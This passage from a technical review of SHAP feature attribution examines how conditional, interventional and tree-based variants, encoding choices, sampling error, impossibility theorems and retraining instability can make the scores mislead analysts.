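If only $x_2$ is known, interventional SHAP draws $x_1$ from all the data, so the average output is 0. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ only from rows where $x_2 = 1$, and its average there is 0.8. The two methods agree on all the other values.

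| | Interventional | Conditional, correlation 0.8 | Conditional, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, nothing known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$, only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v$, only $x_2$ known | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $v$, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for $x_1$** | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Score for $x_2$** | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional score for $x_2$ is $\tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4$, so $x_2$ gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. With a correlation of −0.8, the same model at the same input gives $x_2$ a score of −0.4, as if $x_2$ lowered the output.

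This doesn't breach the rule that a feature which contributes nothing should score zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that Shapley's rules apply to the game, meaning the value function. In the conditional game, $x_2$ does contribute, because learning its value moves the expected output from 0 to 0.8. A proof that SHAP satisfies the rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores will score zero.

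The paper also describes a use for this behaviour. If a lender's model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses close substitutes for it, conditional SHAP can reveal the connection.

Conditional values are also much harder to compute, because few real rows match the known values exactly. An analyst can accept near matches, such as anyone within 0.025 feet of a given height, but must then decide what counts as similar for every feature. Even near matches run out when many features are known. The alternative is to fit a second model to estimate the averages, but its quality is hard to check because nobody knows the true averages except in simple synthetic data.

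### The same function, two trees

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was originally meant to estimate conditional values from the training rows that reached each split, which takes little compute. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general it converges to neither the conditional nor the interventional values, however much data there are.

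Suppose two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1 in 40% of the training rows, both 0 in another 40%, and different in the remaining 20%, with each feature equal to 1 in half of those. A tree outputs 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. It can test $x_1$ first or $x_2$ first without changing any prediction.

If the tree splits on $x_1$ first and only $x_1$ is known, the calculation follows the branch for $x_1 = 1$. In that branch, 80% of the training rows have $x_2 = 1$, so the value is 0.8, as in conditional SHAP. If only $x_2$ is known, the calculation averages over both branches of the top split, each with half the rows, so the value is 0.5, as in interventional SHAP.

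| Input (1, 1) | $v$, only $x_1$ known | $v$, only $x_2$ known | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the top | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the top | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The feature at the top of the tree gets three times as much credit as the other feature, although the function treats them identically. Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well, but have different top-ranked features over a sizeable part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a pair in which one feature's score is positive for one tree and negative for the other.

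Two models with identical behaviour should get identical scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is the hardest variant to defend by that standard, because it can score such models differently. When features are independent, the path-dependent values match the interventional ones and the problem disappears. Analysts can also avoid the problem by supplying background data, if they have it.

### Running the model on inputs that never occur

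Interventional SHAP passes the test of the two trees and gives zero to a feature the model ignores, but it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. This happens, for example, if the two Gaussian features from earlier, with a correlation of 0.8, both equal 2. In real rows where $x_1 = 2$, $x_2$ averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value below −1 is more than four standard deviations below that average. Interventional SHAP combines $x_1 = 2$ with such a value 16% of the time.

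This does no harm when $f = x_1$, but training does little to control a model's output where there are no data. Suppose training produced a model that outputs $x_1$ but adds 10 whenever $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 3. Only about one real input in a million meets that condition, so no ordinary test would distinguish this model from $f = x_1$. Yet interventional SHAP gives the two models different scores. For the input $(2,2)$, the value with only $x_1$ known rises from 2 to 3.59, and the scores change from $(2, 0)$ to $(2.79, -0.79)$.

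The −0.79 correctly describes the function, which does include the extra 10. But it is useless to someone who wants to know what drives the model's decisions about real cases, and nothing in the output indicates that the value depends on impossible ones.

### What correlated features do to explanations of malware detectors

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines these problems in models that flag malicious Windows programs. The models use features of a program file, such as how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, which text strings the file contains and which outside functions it calls. Compressing or encrypting a program changes many of these features at once, so they are far from independent.

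The paper proves four lemmas, one of which concerns interventional SHAP. This method takes some groups of features from the file under analysis and the rest from other files. The lemma shows that if the groups are statistically dependent, the mixed files have a different distribution from real files. This follows almost directly from the definition of dependence, and it doesn't show how far the distributions differ or how much the scores change as a result.

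The other three concern conditional SHAP. Suppose that $m$ features each reveal the same hidden fact, such as whether a program is compressed, and the model uses only one of them. Then every one of the $m$ features gets the same score:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big)$$

When $m$ features carry the same information, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally among them, even if the model uses only one. Whichever feature is added first reveals all the information, and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. With ten such features, the one the model uses gets a tenth of the credit it would get alone.

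The substitutes don't have to be perfect. If a model uses feature $B$ and ignores a correlated feature $R$, then $R$ still gets

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big)$$

The 0.4 for $x_2$ in the Gaussian example illustrates this lemma. The last lemma states that the sign of $\phi_R$ can reverse when the data change but the model doesn't, as it did when the correlation went from 0.8 to −0.8. This matters in malware detection because an analyst who moved to a newer collection of files could see a feature switch from suspicious to reassuring even though the detector was the same.

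Mohseni and colleagues measured how dependent the features are in three public datasets. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, text strings and byte randomness are clearly correlated. For EMBER-2024, they instead report that pairs of feature groups predict the outcome better together than separately, by up to about 0.20 bits. They take this as evidence that interventional SHAP will produce unrealistic files, but features can jointly predict an outcome without depending on each other. For example, two fair coins are independent even if the outcome depends on whether they match, and every combination of the two is realistic.

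In their main experiment, Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution lemma on EMBER-2018. The detectors were LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used kinds of tree ensemble. Both rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. The researchers added exact copies of existing features and measured how much credit the originals lost. With one copy of each, the lemma predicts a 50% loss.

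| | Result |
|---|---|
| Total credit of 20 original features before copying | 4.08 |
| Total credit of the same 20 features after copying | 2.06 (a loss of 49.5%) |
| Total credit of their copies | 2.26 |
| LightGBM, average loss with up to 100 copies added | 44.6% (median 44.3%) |
| XGBoost, average loss with up to 100 copies added | 37.9% (median 28.9%) |

Accuracy stayed the same. The results for XGBoost were erratic, with the original features losing more than 80% of their credit in some groups and gaining credit in others.

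The 49.5% is very close to the prediction, but it probably has a different cause. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, yet they explain the results by how LightGBM and XGBoost choose among identical columns when building trees. That can happen only if the trees were trained with the copies included. If a tree splits on a copy, the model uses that copy, and a faithful method should give it credit. The lemma is about copies that the model ignores, and both versions of TreeSHAP give such a feature exactly zero. The loss also did not keep growing as more copies of the same feature were added, although the lemma predicts that it would. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the trees rarely or never split on the additional copies.

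The experiment is therefore weak evidence about conditional SHAP, but it shows that a single feature's score means little when the data contain near-duplicates of that feature. Adding up the duplicates' scores helps. In the lemma, the $m$ shares add up to the undivided amount, and in the experiment the originals and copies together got 4.32, only 6% more than the originals had alone. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic, which analysts should use only with a stated data distribution and a check by domain experts.

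### A score of zero for the only feature that matters

SHAP scores can mislead even when all the features are independent, in which case interventional and conditional SHAP coincide. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives examples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses one with two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $x_1 = 1$, the model outputs 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $3/2$ when $x_2 = 1$ and $-1/2$ when $x_2 = 0$.

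The input to explain is $(1,1)$, and its output is 1. Having $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, whatever the value of $x_2$. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the output, so only $x_1$ is relevant here.

| Known features | Outputs to average | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
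| $x_1 = 1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values follow directly:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

The relevant feature, $x_1$, scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.25. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the expected output by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem isn't limited to models with only a few possible values.

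Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. The new $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the same output, or one within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $v(S)$ is 1 exactly when $S$ contains $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

Checking a guarantee over every possible input to a complex model is rarely practical, so nuSHAP, the software from Létoffé and colleagues, can check it over a sample of inputs instead. It estimates the scores from random orders of features. They compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a flower data set with four features to 0.00 for a neural network on images of digits. They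 see "essentially no correlation", which fits the larger data sets better than the small ones. But a low overlap doesn't show that SHAP is at fault. In an image with hundreds of pixels, a few pixel values may match no other image in the sample, and they then count as a guarantee only because nothing in the sample contradicts them.

One can defend Shapley values in these examples by noting that they were built to divide a total, not to test relevance. The total here is $1 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$, the amount by which the output exceeds its average. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ contributes none of that excess, so zero is its correct share, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter. Létoffé and colleagues also describe the Shapley value as a way to divide a game's worth, and both papers attribute the problem to the choice of value function rather than to Shapley's formula.

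I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics but not of how people use it.

Readers commonly take a score of zero to mean that a feature made no difference, and an auditor who did so here would dismiss the one feature that determines the output. Changing $x_1$ to 0 and rerunning the model would expose the mistake, since the output goes from 1 to $3/2$. Looking at more inputs would also expose it, because $x_1$ scores 0.5 at $(1,0)$ and −0.5 at $(0,0)$.

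The remedy's value function depends only on whether the output is guaranteed, so the scores are never negative and always add up to 1. A loan applicant therefore can't learn from them whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, or by how much.

### Credit for features that nobody needs

Developers often use SHAP rankings to decide which features to keep. The typical error in this use is a positive score for a feature that the others make redundant. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this error with a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome $Y$, with random noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide no further information about $Y$.

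In this example, $v(S)$ measures how well the best possible model could predict $Y$ from the features in $S$, so the scores describe the data, not any particular model. The table shows how much each feature adds in each of the six orders, and orders that give the same result share a line.

| Order of joining | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ first (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
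| $X_2$ first (two orders) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1$, then $X_3$, then $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $X_1$, then $X_2$, then $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap replaces the average with the minimum. A feature that adds nothing in even one order scores zero, and only $X_3$ survives.

This works under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it adds nothing to any larger set. Suppressor variables violate this condition. In the earlier example with $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, $x_2$ adds nothing on its own, so MinShap would discard it, even though it makes the prediction perfect once $x_1$ is known. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming, among other things, that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. That assumption is often false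 in medicine, where a disease causes the symptoms and test results that a model uses to detect it.

In tests on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 samples each, MinShap used 50 random orders and selected the right features more accurately than three standard selection methods. It was also more consistent than the two that, like MinShap, work with any kind of model. The feature sets it selected in different simulations overlapped by 78% to 98%, compared with 67% to 74% for a method that drops one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. With only 1,000 samples, however, using more orders made MinShap miss more real features, because each additional order is another chance for a noisy estimate to fall near zero.

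### The same person, coded differently

Scores can also depend on how an analyst encodes the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1. Both versions of the model make the same prediction for him, but the baseline is male in the first and female in the second. An average baseline removes the discrepancy, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female.

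Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied more ordinary choices, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they retrained the model on age ranges, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

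These shifts may be accurate, since a model trained on age ranges is a different model and may rely less on age. Hwang and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. When they grouped ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with its range's median, age fell from first place to fifth for one person. That explanation is misleading, because it describes the model's response to an age the person doesn't have.

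Their experiments with race gave similar results. On public health insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, because a merged category can't show differences between the people in it.

Hwang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its scores add up to the same yes-or-no prediction that the model made. Between 89% and 97% of the explanations with age ranges passed this test, as did at least 98% of those with merged races. These high pass rates mostly reflect how weak the test is, since scores that divide credit wrongly can still add up to the same prediction. A stricter test would check that SHAP received exactly the same input as the model and that the scores add up to the model's exact output.

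A model's owner, who usually controls the coding, the background data and the choice of variant, can make such explanations misleading on purpose.

### Too few samples

Even with the right value function and the right input, the software usually returns an estimate. Interventional SHAP averages over a background sample, and Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the sample's size, so halving the error takes four times as many rows. For $f = x_1$ in the Gaussian example, the estimated score for $x_1$ is 1 minus the background average of $x_1$, so its standard error is 0.1 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. TreeSHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. An error of 0.1 hardly matters to a score of 1, but it could easily reorder features with scores of 0.15 and 0.20.

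Kernel SHAP also has sampling error because it evaluates only some of the possible sets of features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compares several sampling methods against exact values. With 10 and 79 features, the most accurate was a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled set with its complement (all the other features). With 280 features, methods that concentrate their samples on the features with the most variable contributions did better. Adding 100 features that had no effect on the model made the estimates converge more slowly, so data with many irrelevant features needs more samples than the number of useful features would suggest.

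If every run uses the same background rows, rerunning the software with a new random seed reveals this second kind of error but not the first. Interventional TreeSHAP gives identical scores for a given background sample, which can make a poor sample look reliable. To detect the first kind of error, an analyst has to change the background rows as well.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct SHAP errors caused by poor replacement values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To assess the word "plot", SHAP replaces it with other words, which bring their own associations. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gives "practice is fun but brief" 51%. With random replacements, SHAP usually misranks "plot" and "but" relative to a reference ranking, even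 with larger samples. That reference is only the best-scoring of several rankings that language researchers proposed, so the example shows how much the replacement matters more clearly than it shows which ranking is right.

The table matches each variant with a check that an analyst can run on a real model.

| Variant | Question answered | Known failure | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
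| Single baseline | How do the features account for the difference from one reference input? | Scores depend on an arbitrary reference; a feature that equals its reference value scores zero | Repeat with other reasonable baselines and codings |
| Interventional SHAP | What do the features contribute if the absent ones vary independently of the known ones? | Scores can depend on the model's output for impossible inputs | Compare the mixed inputs with real ones, and see whether the unrealistic ones drive the score |
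| Conditional SHAP | How does learning a feature's value change the expected output? | Credits features that the model ignores; divides credit among duplicates; signs can change with the data | Change the feature alone and see whether the output moves |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | None that depends only on the model's behaviour | Different scores for trees that compute the same function | Compare with interventional scores for the same model |
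| Any of these, read as a test of relevance | How do the features share the difference between the output and its reference value? | Zero for a feature that fixes the output | Change the feature alone, at several different inputs |
| Shapley values used to select features | How much does a feature add on average over all orders? | Positive scores for redundant features | Retrain without the feature and compare accuracy |
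| nuSHAP | Which features' values are enough to guarantee the output? | No direction or size; guarantees may hold only in the sample | Test the guarantee on new inputs |
| Kernel SHAP and other sampled estimates | The same as the exact values | Random error from few feature sets or background rows | Repeat with new seeds and new background rows |
| DeepSHAP | The same as interventional SHAP, approximately | Systematic error in nonlinear networks | Compare with exact values on a few features |

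## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

More samples or a better value function can correct many of the errors in particular SHAP variants. Neither helps when the scores don't contain the answer to the reader's question. Researchers have proved that this can happen when the question is how an output responds to small changes in the input. They have also proved that no single ranking of correlated features can be right for every model that retraining might produce.

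### Opposite behaviour, identical scores

Suppose two models each take one feature $t$ between 0 and 1, and we want to explain their outputs at $t = 1$ against a baseline of $t = 0$. Model A is $f(t) = t$. Model B is $2t$ up to $t = 0.75$ and $3 - 2t$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But reducing the feature slightly from 1 would lower A's output and raise B's.

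A reader can't tell A from B by interpreting the score differently. Suppose a reader who sees a score of 1 answers "rising" with probability $p$. The reader is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$. These are the sensitivity and specificity on this pair of models, and they sum to 1, as they would for guessing.

SHAP usually averages over many baselines, which separates A from B but not from every falling model. Model C in the table stays at 0 until $t = 0.5$, climbs as $6t - 3$ until $t = 0.75$ and then falls as $3 - 2t$. Its average output over $t$ is 0.5, the same as A's, so SHAP gives both a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

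| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Behaviour at 1 | Score with baseline 0 | Score with every $t$ equally likely as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | Rising | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | Falling | 1 | 0.125 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 | Falling | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | Flat | 1 | 0.25 |

Model D's output rises as $2t$ until $t = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used this shape to argue against the gradient. It also counts against Integrated Gradients if the reader wants to know whether a small change to the input would affect the output, because the method gives a score of 1 where the output is flat and a small change has no effect.

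### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, proved that every complete and linear attribution method has this weakness, however many features the model has. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of smaller models, its attributions are the sum of theirs. The proof needs this only for models that add up one separate function per feature. There, each feature must get the score that its own function would get as a model by itself, and completeness fixes that score:

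$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

Here $X_i$ takes its values from the baseline, which may be one reference input or a distribution. The formula doesn't include the slope of $f_i$ at the input.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and neural networks can easily represent those. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside the region in question. For a question about behaviour within 0.1 of the input, some baseline values must lie more than 0.1 away.

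The argument then generalises the comparison of A and C:

1. Start with a model for which the answer to the reader's question is "yes", for example one that rises at the input.
2. Change one feature's function close to the input so that the answer becomes "no", but keep the output at the input itself.
3. Change the same function further away until its average over the baseline returns to its old value.
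4. Every score is now the same as before, so any test based on the scores treats the two models alike.

It follows that, in the worst case over the models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The bound holds for any way of turning the scores into an answer, including rules that use all the features' scores together. It applies when the hospital asks whether a model responds to a watermark on a particular X-ray, and when the loan applicant asks whether requesting a smaller loan would lower the predicted risk.

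Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP meet the conditions. Conditional SHAP doesn't, because it can give credit to a feature whose own function is zero, as it did with the unused feature in $f = x_1$. Being exempt from the bound for this reason is hardly an advantage. When the features are independent, conditional and interventional SHAP give the same attributions, so the bound applies to both.

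Replacing one complete and linear method with another is unlikely to help either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. For the additive models in the proof, the attributions are identical because the formula above determines every score.

Some developers have responded to the theorem by dropping its axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method for large models that deliberately doesn't satisfy completeness or linearity, so its token scores don't have to add up to a class prediction. But avoiding the theorem doesn't make a method reliable, since the theorem doesn't apply to a list of random numbers either. It also doesn't apply to the gradient, which gives the correct direction for A and B at the input. Yet using B's gradient of −2 to estimate its output at $t =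 0.5$ gives a rise from 1 to 2, when the output there is still 1.

### Are the bad cases rare?

A method could perform well on nearly every model and still have a worst-case sum of 1, because the worst case may be too contrived to occur in practice. Model C, for example, had to be shaped precisely to match A's average, and nothing about training makes such a match likely.

A small calculation shows how different the average case can be from the worst case. In random models $f(t) = at + bt^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal draws, the feature's score at $t = 1$ with a baseline of 0 is $a + b$, and the slope is $a + 2b$. The two have opposite signs in about 10% of these models. Reading a positive score as "rising" would therefore give a sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.9 each, far better than guessing. For polynomials of higher degree with the same kind of random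 coefficients, the error rate grows towards one in six. The error rate depends on which models are likely, so this calculation doesn't establish the rate for trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, comparing sensitivity with the false alarm rate at every possible score threshold. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often predicted the networks' responses to local changes little better than guessing. This finding is more damaging for practice because nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method. But a result for one range of changes may not hold for another.

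Restricting the type of model is a more dependable way to avoid the theorem than hoping for a favourable model. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the baseline average, so a reader who knows the distance can recover the weight exactly. The theorem doesn't apply because a linear model can't offset a change near the input with a change further away. Attributions become less informative about a model's local behaviour as the model becomes more flexible, and people most need help understanding flexible models.

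### Running the model instead

For the models in the table, one more evaluation answers the question. At $t = 0.9$, A outputs 0.9, and B and C output 1.2. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly at relevant inputs.

The number of model evaluations needed depends on how many features the question involves. Suppose an effect shows up at a share $q$ of the points in the range that matters. Then $n$ randomly chosen points all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one half, five points all miss it only 3% of the time. When several features have to change together, $q$ is usually much smaller. For example, if each of ten features has to fall in the right half of its range, $q$ is 1 in 1,024, and it takes about 3,500 points to reduce the risk of missing the effect to the same 3%. That many evaluations are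 practical for a small tabular model but may not be for a large language model.

Direct evaluation has other limits. Like planted shortcuts, it helps only with questions that somebody has thought to ask. When features are correlated, changing one alone can still produce an input that never occurs, so the evaluator has to decide which changes are realistic. The evaluator makes that decision openly, whereas with SHAP it is built into the choice of background data, often without the user noticing.

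### Was SHAP ever meant to answer such questions?

A defender of SHAP can fairly object that the theorem tests the method on a task it was never meant to perform. In both A and B, the output goes from 0 to 1 and the only feature accounts for the whole change, so a score of 1 is correct as a share of the total, and the theorem does not contradict that.

The objection does limit the conclusion. The theorem allows a complete and linear method to be faithful in the sense of dividing a total correctly, and a reader who wants only that can ignore the theorem. But people also use attributions to advise applicants and to find features that a model shouldn't respond to. In the earlier example of $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the Shapley values gave the wrong size for the effect of removing $x_2$. The theorem rules out any general correction for this error, because two models with identical scores can need opposite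 corrections.

### One ranking for many models

The trouble so far has been that many models can share one set of scores. Retraining creates the reverse difficulty, because one data set can lead to many models with different scores. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores across a data set. They want a ranking to have three properties:

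- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores that add up to the output.

Their premise is that when $j$ and $k$ are collinear, training can produce a model $f$ that gives $j$ more importance and another model $f'$ that gives $k$ more. The proof takes four lines:

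1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Say it is $j$.
2. A stable ranking then puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$ as well.
3. A faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$ for $f'$.
4. The ranking can't do both, so no ranking has all three properties.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so the logic is sound. It is also nearly obvious, since one fixed list can't describe two models that differ. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether its premise holds, and on how often and how strongly real models disagree.

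Suppose one training run on the two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.8 produces $f = x_1$ and another produces $f' = x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, interventional SHAP gives scores of $(1, 0)$ for the first model and $(0, 1)$ for the second. Conditional SHAP gives $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, so the scores are closer together but the ranking of the features still reverses.

Collinearity makes such reversals likely because the data provide little information about how to divide the weight between the features. In an ordinary linear regression on two features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between their estimated weights is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.98, it is 50 times as large as it would be without correlation. The predictions stay about as accurate, because moving weight from one feature to the other barely changes them.

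However, correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues retrained models on a breast-cancer data set with 30 features. Two measures of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance flipped only 2% of the time. On data from 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none had an unstable order. Borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much.

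### How lopsided does a boosted model become?

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Caraker and colleagues argue that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to choose. Once that feature is in use, only the part of the other that it can't predict still adds anything, and that part has $1-\rho^2$ of the original variance. If there are $T$ trees, they put the number of splits on the first feature at $T/(2-\rho^2)$ and on the other at $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the two is

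$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about 5.3 for two features that may be equally useful. The formula was tested by counting the splits in boosted models trained on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features.

| Ratio of splits | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
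| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratios run from 1.3 to 2.5, well below the predicted 5.3. Part of the reason is that a tree with a single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of a Gaussian feature's variance, so the first feature can't account for all the variance it shares with the other. Multiplying $\rho^2$ by a fitted factor of 0.60 gives a ratio of 1.95 for single-split trees, close to the measured 1.99. No such factor makes the formula fit trees of depth 10, whose ratios are lopsided even when the correlation is weak. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. Their Lean proof confirms that the ratio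 follows from the assumed numbers of splits, but not that real boosted trees have those numbers.

The ratio also depends on the type of model. Random forests train their trees independently, so no early choice carries over, and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, tends to keep one feature and drop the other when data is limited and correlations are high. With unlimited data, however, it gives equal weights to two features that have equal effects and a correlation below 1. Caraker and colleagues' claim that the lasso's ratio is infinite at any positive correlation is therefore too strong.

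### Unstable rankings in 52 of 77 data sets

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to find out how common the problem is. On each, they trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found that 52 data sets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

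Their introduction says the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the data sets, but the survey doesn't show that. A data set counts toward the 68% if it has one unstable pair of features, even if both features hardly matter. Data sets with more features have more pairs, so they have more chances to count.

The 68% figure also may not be the lower bound they take it to be. They point out that with only 20 models, a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% would pass the test just 32% of the time, so the survey misses many borderline pairs. But their figures also show that a pair with a true rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time by chance. A data set with 20 such pairs, if they behaved independently, would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable even though no pair's true rate exceeded the threshold. The survey establishes that reversals among correlated features are common, but not how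 often they affect the features a reader cares about.

Other experiments do separate the effect of retraining from other possible causes. On the breast-cancer data, 20 retrained neural networks had unstable rankings for 87% of all pairs. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and reran Kernel SHAP with fresh samples of 50 background rows, 11% of pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, 4% were unstable. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks rather than errors in estimating SHAP values.

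*Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from electrocardiogram-reading networks trained with different seeds on the same data. The average correlation was only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The paper cites the principle that models which compute the same function should get similar attributions, but networks can perform equally well without computing the same function. They can reach the same diagnoses from different parts of the signal, in which case faithful maps should differ.

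### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up on ranking every pair. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different seeds, computes the importance of every feature in each, and averages. If the average difference between two features is small compared with its variation across models, the analyst reports a tie. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

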